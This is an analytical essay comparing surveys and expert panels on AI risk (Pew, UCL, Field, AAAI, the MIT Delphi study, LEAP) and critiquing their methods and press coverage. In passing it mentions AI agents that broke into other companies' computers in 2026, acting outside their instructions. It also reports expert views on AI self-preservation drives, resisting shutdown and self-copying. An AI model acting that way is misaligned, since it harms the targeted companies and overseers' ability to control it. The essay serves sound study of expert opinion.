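| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

Inaccurate information ranked first among the experts' concerns in the Pew survey, much as misinformation topped the UCL checklist. None of Pew's seven items is about losing control of AI, so the survey cannot show how experts would have ranked that danger. In the closest question, Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" within twenty years. Of the experts, 20% called this extremely or very likely and another 30% somewhat likely. Pew did not define "major harm", so respondents may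 have had anything from fatal medical errors to human extinction in mind.

Job loss shows how much the form of a question can matter. It came fourth in the UCL open question, ahead of bias and privacy, but last on Pew's list by a wide margin. Only 7% of Pew's experts were "extremely concerned" about job loss, compared with 23% for bias, so the difference doesn't seem to come from a small group of very worried people who would name jobs first without raising the average much. Pew surveyed only people in the United States, which may explain part of the difference. Unemployment is also a familiar fear about machines, so people probably think of it quickly and may name it first without rating it as the most serious.

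Gender differences were even clearer in Pew's survey than in the UCL survey. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, inaccurate information and misuse of data. 24% of the women and 11% of the men were more concerned than excited about AI. Three-quarters of Pew's experts were men, so the results mostly reflect the less worried group.

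### A survey of AI scientists from before ChatGPT

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed American AI scientists in March and April 2022, several months before ChatGPT launched. Luye Bao, then a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, searched a database of journal articles for authors at US institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Bao reached 29,655 people, and 2,352 of them completed at least 80% of the questionnaire, a response rate of 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues describe their own 7.6% response rate as in line with Bao's, but their figure includes people who gave up partway, and their comparable rate is closer to 5.3%.

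Respondents rated the likelihood of five risks and five benefits on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The scientists rated AI giving some people too much power as the most likely risk, with an average of 5.2, followed by AI displacing workers (5.0), threatening personal liberties (4.6), worsening inequality (4.5) and changing "what it means to be human" (3.8). The list did not include loss of control. Concentration of power, the top risk here, ranked only thirteenth in the UCL open question, and Pew did not ask about it.

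The scientists' ratings of the risks were within 0.3 points of the American public's in 2020, but the scientists rated most benefits much higher. For example, they rated the chance of AI strengthening the economy at 5.2 on average, compared with the public's 3.7. Two years later, UCL and Pew also found that researchers were much more hopeful than the public but worried about many of the same things.

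Bao then used a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, rated both risks and benefits as high. Bao and two colleagues published an analysis in 2025, apparently of the same survey, since the number of respondents is identical. In its results, as quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues, the group that rated both as high is again 41%, but the group that saw high risks and low benefits is 9.5% instead of 21%. The smaller groups evidently depend on choices in the analysis.

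The large ambivalent group is relevant to the UCL survey, in which 87% of researchers said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. Many of those researchers may also have thought the risks were high.

### The case for open questions

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question because they object to the usual surveys of AI researchers. They think that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. It also fixes the subject in advance, so a researcher who thinks extinction is a distraction can only give a low number. In their view, this hides the uncertainty and disagreement that are normal in science.

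O'Donovan and colleagues are also concerned that a few company leaders and famous scientists dominate public debate about AI, while the thousands of people who do most of the research have little part in it. They draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed. They define risk broadly, as a possible threat to anything people value, including livelihoods and democratic institutions as well as lives. By that definition, a list of risks written by specialists in one kind of danger will always leave something out.

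About one in twenty researchers named hype as a worry, and a similar number named the public's failure to understand AI. Neither was among the eleven scenarios that Grace and colleagues asked about, and hype was not on Pew's list either. Others worried about losing their own skills, or about leading research moving out of universities. A questionnaire with only fixed options would have missed most of these worries.

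An open question is also much harder to criticize as leading. Thomas Dietterich objected that AI Impacts had written its questions from the perspective of people who already feared disaster. That objection doesn't apply to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", because the roughly 126 researchers who wrote about existential risk chose the subject themselves. Karanam sees their answers as a sign that the idea has spread from a niche in Silicon Valley into mainstream thinking about AI, though it remains a minority worry.

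Two of the team's claims for its method are too strong. A wide range of answers shows that researchers differ from one another, but not that any of them is unsure, so it offers little support for MacKenzie's idea. Questions about probability also don't always hide disagreement, since the AI Impacts answers varied widely. Readers can't see that variation from the median alone, but they would miss just as much if they saw only the "3%" figure.

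The open question is the better way to find out what is on researchers' minds, but it cannot show how likely or how bad they think any danger is. Karanam accepts part of this, writing that the value of the answers does not lie in "their predictive power". If so, the 3% is a fact about AI researchers and is not evidence of whether the danger is real. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That advice may be sound, but a list of worries cannot support it without an argument about the risks themselves.

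### Do researchers see AI as "normal technology"?

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to earlier inventions such as electricity and the internet.

Some of the evidence supports the case made by O'Donovan and colleagues. The most common answers are about people using AI badly, which can happen with any technology. One respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried instead about what people would do with much less capable systems. The low share for existential risk among those who see AGI as inevitable also supports the case. So does a survey the team cites, in which 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that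 scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

The UCL survey had no question about what kind of technology respondents think AI is, and most of their answers don't make it clear. The categories that most clearly suggest a modest view of AI, hype and public misunderstanding, cover at most 10.5% of answers. Existential risk, alignment and advanced AI, which suggest the opposite view, cover at most 9.4%. About 80% of answers or more fall into none of these five categories.

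Worries about malicious use are especially hard to interpret. A researcher who expects superintelligence might worry most that a dictator or terrorist will get hold of it. Karanam notes that few people who wrote about misuse said what kind they had in mind, so the category could include both spam and engineered plagues.

Other answers fit the "normal technology" reading poorly. Twice as many respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable as disagreed, and few people would call a machine that can do most of what humans do "normal" in the everyday sense. Pew asked American AI experts a more direct question, how likely AI was to "think on its own" within twenty years. They were evenly split, with 47% saying it was at least somewhat likely and 48% saying it was not too likely or not at all likely.

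The AI Impacts results also support this, since 38% of researchers in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That survey used a different sample, which could explain some of the contrast with UCL's 3.4%. Still, it is hard to believe that almost all researchers regard AI as ordinary when so many, asked directly, see a substantial chance of disaster. A more cautious conclusion is that most AI researchers in mid-2024, when asked for one worry, thought first of harms that people were already causing with AI or could soon cause.

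AI systems have changed a lot since researchers answered the UCL survey in June and July 2024. Tech Brew pointed out in April 2025 that the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. It also came before AI agents were in wide use, and two years before the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026. Few respondents could have seen an AI system act outside its instructions on a real company's servers when they answered. Yet the paper, which appeared in March 2026, uses the present tense to state that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks".

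## Surveys that test agreement with arguments about AI risk

Some surveys split the argument that people could lose control of AI into separate claims and ask researchers whether they agree with each one. The answers show which claims researchers disagree about and which beliefs go with high or low concern. A researcher who isn't worried about losing control may think that very capable systems are far off, that they will have no goals of their own, or that people will always be able to switch them off. Giving the risk a low probability or ranking job loss as the top concern doesn't reveal which of these the researcher believes. Agreement questions don't produce a ranking, though, because a respondent can agree that any number of risks deserve attention.

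### Field's survey of common objections

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested nine such claims. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Severin Field ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA:AI, a program in Cambridge, UK, and emailed it to 1,090 people. Most had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 100 were PhD students. Field also invited safety researchers from the fellowship, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Of those invited, 111 (about 10%) responded, and 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire. Two-thirds of respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry as engineers or researchers, and 9% were safety researchers.

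Field took transcripts of 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts, used a language model to extract the main objections to worrying about AI, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | All: share agreeing | Safety researchers: mean | Academics: mean | Industry: mean |
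|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
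| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups are very small. The averages in the safety column almost certainly come from seven people, because each is a multiple of one-seventh. By the same reasoning, those in the industry column come from fourteen people.

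The last row is the survey's best-known result, which the abstract gives as 78%. The statement is easy to agree with, because a researcher can think that colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe and still rank misinformation higher. 77% agreed with it and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

Respondents also understood "catastrophic risk" differently. One said the biggest misconception about it was that it comes from rogue AI, when the real danger was "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and inequality. Someone with that view could agree that catastrophic risk is a concern without expecting AI to escape control.

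### Tools and agents

Field concludes that experts fall into two camps. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, expects drives such as self-preservation to emerge, and thinks technical researchers should be concerned.

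These beliefs also correlate with preferences about when to build AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. Confidence in the off switch may make people want AGI sooner, or people who want AGI may find reasons to think it controllable.

The evidence that the beliefs go together is stronger than the evidence for two separate camps. Field drew a network linking pairs of statements with a correlation of at least 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations of that size can occur even if most people's views fall between the two camps. At least a fifth of respondents agreed with statements from both camps, which suggests that many people's views do fall in between.

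In the table, safety researchers were only slightly more likely than other researchers to expect self-preservation drives, but they disagreed much more strongly that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Because there were only seven safety researchers, the first difference could easily be due to chance, though the second probably isn't. Many AI researchers seem to accept that advanced systems may resist being switched off, but doubt that the resistance would succeed.

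### Does knowing the literature explain concern?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, a system built to cure a disease and a system built to make money would both be more likely to succeed if nobody switched them off.

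In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, whereas the abstract gives only 21% as the share who "had heard of" it. Respondents were much more familiar with the alignment problem, which 47% knew well or fairly well.

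The respondents who were least concerned were also the least familiar with these concepts. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

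The paper's conclusion calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, which goes further than the data allow. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Respondents may also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of them expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is the main prediction of instrumental convergence, although most barely knew the term.

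The modest link has at least three possible explanations. The one Field prefers is that learning about the arguments may make researchers more concerned. Field tested this on a small scale by randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts, of which three were warnings about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. The warnings had no significant effect on opinions compared with the article. With roughly 22 people per text and only a few minutes of reading, the test could have missed a real effect, but it doesn't support the idea that skeptics simply haven't heard the arguments. Field takes the result as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, which is in tension with attributing skepticism to unfamiliarity.

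The influence could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and some of them join safety fellowships, where they learn the vocabulary. The AI Impacts surveys did not establish the direction of influence either.

Alternatively, the sample may have created much of the link. Field recruited a handful of safety researchers who were bound to know the terms and to be concerned. If they knew instrumental convergence well, then by a rough calculation their presence alone could produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. Field also acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Researchers who know the arguments and reject them may have seen little point in taking part. Familiarity doesn't have to mean agreement. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis,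 Ackerl and Heil, 2026), for instance, reviews this literature critically to bring out the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk.

An easy first check on the sample would be to leave out the safety researchers and recalculate the correlations. A better one would be to draw machine learning researchers at random and pay them enough that the uninterested also answer. If the link then disappeared, the way respondents were recruited probably produced it. To separate the other two explanations, a team could ask the same researchers about their knowledge and their concern every year and see which tends to change first. A more convincing study would randomly assign researchers either to take a serious course on the arguments for and against AI risk or to study something else, then ask both groups the same questions months later. It should test whether people understand the arguments,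 since Field's respondents only rated their own familiarity. Field has since interviewed researchers, which makes it possible to ask why they reject an argument.

### The 36% and "nuclear-level catastrophe"

An earlier survey shows how easily a question about agreement can turn into a prediction. In May and June 2022, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots, about controversies in their discipline. They advertised the survey through Twitter, mailing lists and a conference, and 480 people completed it. The analysis covered the 327 who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main venues, about 5% of all researchers who met that requirement. Americans were heavily overrepresented.

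For one statement, respondents judged whether it was "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could cause a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% (at most 118 people) agreed. This includes those who answered "weakly agree", the option the instructions recommended for anyone leaning even slightly toward agreement.

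"Plausible" has no fixed probability, so a respondent could reasonably agree whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. The statement also doesn't mention loss of control. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary posted on a web forum, notes that respondents' comments interpreted it in many ways, including as AI systems that fail in unfamiliar situations and set off weapons. Other respondents objected that AI doesn't make decisions, because people choose its data and its uses. Some found the comparison with nuclear war too extreme and would have agreed with a milder version, so the 36% probably understates how many saw a risk of serious harm.

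Stanford University's annual AI Index report repeated the result in April 2023, bringing it to a much wider audience. Bove (2023) covered it for Fortune in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*.

The Fortune article dropped the word "plausible" and credited the answers to "Stanford researchers surveyed", although Stanford had only reprinted them. In the Fox News article *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, Koberg (2023) misquoted "plausible" as "possible" but reported that more researchers had disagreed with the statement than agreed. The news site IT-Online changed the statement most, reporting that more than a third of experts believe AI "will cause" such a catastrophe this century.

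The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" came from the survey team's own short label for the question, which respondents never saw.

Most of the 36% who found a catastrophe plausible were still optimistic about their field. Michael and colleagues found that 87% of respondents expected the field to have a good overall effect on the world in future, and 23% held both views. Women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%) were more likely to find a catastrophe plausible. The team suggests that the harm AI already does to these groups may have made them more pessimistic about future technology.

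The team also looked for sets of answers that varied together. One set combined the belief that a catastrophe is plausible with doubts about the scientific value of most NLP research and about the field's attempts to explain its models. The belief that AGI is important and getting closer fell in a different set. Each set explains only about 5% of the variation, and people who took AGI seriously were still somewhat more likely to see a catastrophe as plausible. But the grouping suggests that some respondents feared unreliable systems in dangerous roles more than superhuman ones, a worry that the tool and agent camps in Field's survey don't capture well.

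### Expectations about AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. According to AAAI (2025), two-thirds of the 475 respondents were from academia and about a fifth were students. The 24 researchers who prepared the report included Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Stuart Russell, who disagree about how seriously to take the long-run risks.

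O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, by 77% to 23%. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* adds that 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies develop it, while 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist. The AAAI report, quoted in TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*, took this as a preference for "continued exploration of the topic, within some safeguards".

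These percentages probably come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, only 36% answered the questions in the AAAI chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The percentages on ethics and safety are consistent with a group of 160 respondents. In that group, 75% chose misinformation as one of the most pressing ethical challenges, ahead of privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%), much as in the UCL and Pew surveys. Better coordination between people who study short-term concerns and people who study long-term ones was favored by 56%.

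The 77% figure is little evidence of which risks respondents think matter most. Few people would argue for an *unacceptable* balance of risk and benefit, and a respondent could have chosen the majority option out of worry about either biased software or a machine takeover.

The 76% is more relevant, because researchers' expectations about AGI affect how much weight they give long-run risk. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AGI if it arrives. If she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within thirty years, the chance of losing control of it in that period is at most 2%. If she gives it a 50% chance, the chance of losing control is at most 10%. Doubts about AGI's arrival should therefore lead her to rank near-term concerns higher, but they shouldn't affect her answer to the AI Impacts question where respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence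 will exist.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* cites the 76% figure in this debate. The figure is weak evidence there because it is about one route to AGI, not about dates. A respondent who doubted that route might still expect a new method to succeed within a decade, and "unlikely" could mean a one-in-ten chance. Researchers had also doubted this route before. Only 17% of the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 thought that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important problem in their field, and 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI. Field's safety researchers tended to think they could, which may partly explain why they worry more.

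Events since early 2025 have made these doubts harder to maintain. In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' computers, so systems can now do difficult work and serious damage with much less human help than most respondents had seen. This doesn't strictly refute the 76%, because developers have done more than enlarge their models. By the time of the survey they were already training systems to spend longer "thinking" before they answer, which TechSpot described as an alternative to scaling. Respondents may differ on whether that counts as a "current approach". Still, the belief that AGI is remote is now a weaker practical reason to rank long-run risk low, whichever method produces AGI. Researchers who relied on other reasons, such as confidence in the off switch, have less cause to change their ranking.

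## Expert panels that rate many risks on one scale

The surveys described so far make it hard to compare near-term concerns directly with long-run control risks. AI Impacts, for example, asked respondents for a probability of extinction but only a level of concern about misinformation. Two recent expert panels gave probabilities for a wider range of harms. In late 2025, experts in the Delphi study led by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland rated 24 risks on one scale. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel how likely several specific disasters were.

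### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They invited people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let people volunteer through a public form. They could track responses only to the database invitations and nominations, and 163 of those 826 people (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 came through the form or professional networks, where the number who declined is unknown.

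Panelists needed either two years of relevant work, for example on AI governance or safety, or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The panel therefore differs greatly from the AI authors whom AI Impacts and the UCL team surveyed, most of whom build or apply the technology. About 69% of the panelists worked at universities or other research organizations, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. The panel also included risk managers from banks and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

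The 24 risks come from an MIT database that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include toxic content, discrimination, environmental harm, weak regulation and misalignment, listed in the questionnaire as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear in the table. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood Heatmap*.

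| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
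| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Experts rated the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left these efforts vague and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

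The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, so the five years run to late 2030. In all, 214 experts completed them. After the first round, experts saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments, some summarized by AI, and could change their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for famous participants to sway the others, and the comments can clear up misunderstandings. But the final ratings are no longer independent opinions, because everyone had seen the panel's earlier answers.

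The study's mean severity is the probability-weighted average of the levels on this scale. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% probability of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5 scores 2.55.

### The five most severe risks

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The 95% confidence intervals in parentheses show how much each mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how widely individual experts disagreed.

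| Risk | Experts rating it | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

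"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, hacking or copying themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm. "False information" covers AI systems that unintentionally mislead people.

The five risks have almost the same mean severity, with only 0.05 points between first and fifth, but their chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. Mean severity hides this difference because it counts every step on the scale equally. Moving ten percentage points from "severe" to "catastrophic" adds 0.1 to the mean, the same as moving ten points from "negligible" to "minor". But going from negligible to minor might mean losing $500,000 instead of $5,000, while going from severe to catastrophic might mean two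 million deaths instead of a thousand.

### Three rankings from one panel

Saeri and colleagues also let every expert choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns over the same five years. The study therefore produced three rankings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, on the project's website, lets readers sort the risks by each one. The table compares six risks under business as usual.

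| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Among top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 21.6% at most |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 21.6% at most |
| Misalignment | 3.44 at most | about 17% | about 18% |

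Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics are both tied for first place by mean severity. Dangerous capabilities also come first by chance of catastrophe, but they only tie for fourth among the top concerns, and competitive dynamics do not make the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks lead the concerns, followed by power centralization and by disinformation and influence (22.1%), which covers deliberate propaganda and surveillance.

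The ranking of false information and misalignment also depends on the measure. False information has the higher mean severity, since misalignment is outside the top five, but misalignment has the higher chance of catastrophe. A journalist could cite the same 2025 ratings to report correctly that experts consider misinformation the more severe risk, or that they consider misaligned AI the more likely cause of a catastrophe.

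Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mistakenly presented the five risks with the highest mean severity as the five most likely to be catastrophic. False information doesn't belong on a list of the most likely catastrophes, because its 12.8% is lower than the figures for misalignment, environmental harm (17%) and governance failure (14%). The figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026), as does the 18% who chose misalignment as a top concern. That 18% should be treated with some caution, because PPC Land mistakenly attributes the top share, 27%, to fraud and scams instead of weapons and cyberattacks.

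The order of the top concerns is also less certain than it looks. The published percentages fit a total of 213 respondents, about the number who finished the third round, rather than the full 272. If that is the right total, 57 people chose weapons and cyberattacks, which ranked first, and 46 chose dangerous capabilities, which tied for fourth. The gap is only eleven people, so a second panel could easily reverse their order.

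The ranking also depends on how the study divides up the risks, as it did in the UCL survey. The study has separate categories for false information, for disinformation and influence, and for "loss of consensus reality", in which personalized misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of respondents chose at least one of the last two, depending on how many chose both, so aिसingle category combining them might well have come first.

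Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so the number of raters per risk ranges from 34 (environmental harm) to 163 (lack of transparency). Experts may be especially worried about the risks they study, and some fields may attract more worried people than others. Differences in the severity ranking may therefore partly reflect who rated each risk. A researcher could check this with the study's public data by comparing the scores for misalignment and false information only among experts who rated both.

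### The place of misalignment

The panel thought pragmatic mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual. This is a drop of nearly half, similar to the drops for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The chance of catastrophe from environmental harm falls by less than a third, from 17% to 12%. Catastrophes from misalignment and environmental harm are about equally likely without mitigations, but one from environmental harm is more likely with them.

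This doesn't necessarily mean that the panel thinks misalignment is easier to fix than environmental harm, because 125 experts rated misalignment and only 34 rated environmental harm. The comments on misalignment that experts saw in the third round were mostly skeptical about mitigation. One expert expected it to reduce the risk "by a relatively small amount", and another wrote that "we have no unified theory" for understanding how AI systems come to have goals. But there were only twelve comments, and skeptics may just have been more likely to write one.

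The comments also show serious disagreement behind the average of 17%. Some experts expected that by 2030 AI systems could do 40 to 80 hours of engineering work unaided, enough for a misaligned system to carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Others denied that AI has goals at all and attributed any harm to the human values in its training. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and they list misalignment among the risks that are especially hard to estimate because they lack historical precedent.

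The misalignment category also captures only part of the concern about losing control. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from misaligned systems, and a separate category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people handing key decisions to AI. An expert who feared that an AI system would copy itself onto other computers and resist shutdown could reasonably have put this under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. The paper's supplement describes the 24 categories as mutually exclusive by design, but a footnote in the main text notes that some overlap. Misalignment's rank is therefore a poor measure of how the panel ranks control risks overall.

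The five-year time limit is a bigger obstacle. Saeri and colleagues chose it so that experts could draw on visible trends, and they thought that 10 to 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. The limit is sensible for a regulator planning the next few years, but it excludes most long-run control risk by design, since an expert who expected people to lose control of AI in 2045 should have given that outcome no points.

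### What the panel's "catastrophe" includes

The study's most quoted finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Even with mitigations, every risk has at least a 5% chance. The study's definition of catastrophe covers mass death, but also a loss of $100 billion or a global loss of privacy. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and at that rate losses would exceed $100 billion in five years.

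The question covered harm over the whole period, so experts could add up many small losses. One expert wrote that pragmatic measures against biased AI would "struggle to keep it under $20 billion annually". At that rate, discrimination would reach the catastrophic threshold in five years without any single disaster. Another expert, quoted by PPC Land, objected that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year each lost a year's work, this would count as substantial harm even if everyone else benefited. By the same arithmetic, the harm would count as catastrophic if two million such workers each lost a year's work.

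Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

The format may also have raised the estimates. An expert who had no idea what to expect and spread the points evenly across the five boxes would give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the panel's highest figure. Knowledgeable experts probably didn't go that far, but having five boxes encourages people to put some points in each.

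Combining the 18 probabilities would also be wrong. If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10% would make at least one catastrophe by 2030 about 85% likely. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding up the risks because the categories overlap and the risks affect one another. An AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

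Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that industries such as nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. But engineers can estimate the chance of a dam or reactor failing partly from past failures and physical tests, while the Delphi figures are average opinions about a very broad category of harm, which weakens the comparison. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level rather than an objective threshold, and note that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. They also warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The panel's relative judgments, such as the large gap between dangerous capabilities and false information, are more informative than the claim that any given risk exceeds 10%.

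### Forecasts of specific disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by asking about events that will either happen or not. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The mix of experts is broader than in the Delphi study. The 277 experts who answered the second wave in 2025 were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

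The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). One question asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems were the next most common answer, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Most of these are near-term concerns that don't require AI to escape human control.

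Experts and superforecasters both saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance by 2031 of 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The Delphi panel saw a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. One would expect the Delphi figure to be lower, because its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher and the financial threshold is the same in both studies.

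Several differences between the studies could explain this. LEAP's question covered a single event, while the Delphi experts could count gradual losses and harm to democracy or privacy. The institute reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means, which tend to be higher for such questions. The Delphi experts were also risk specialists judging their own fields. Whatever the cause, the Delphi figures look too high to serve as forecasts of sudden disasters.

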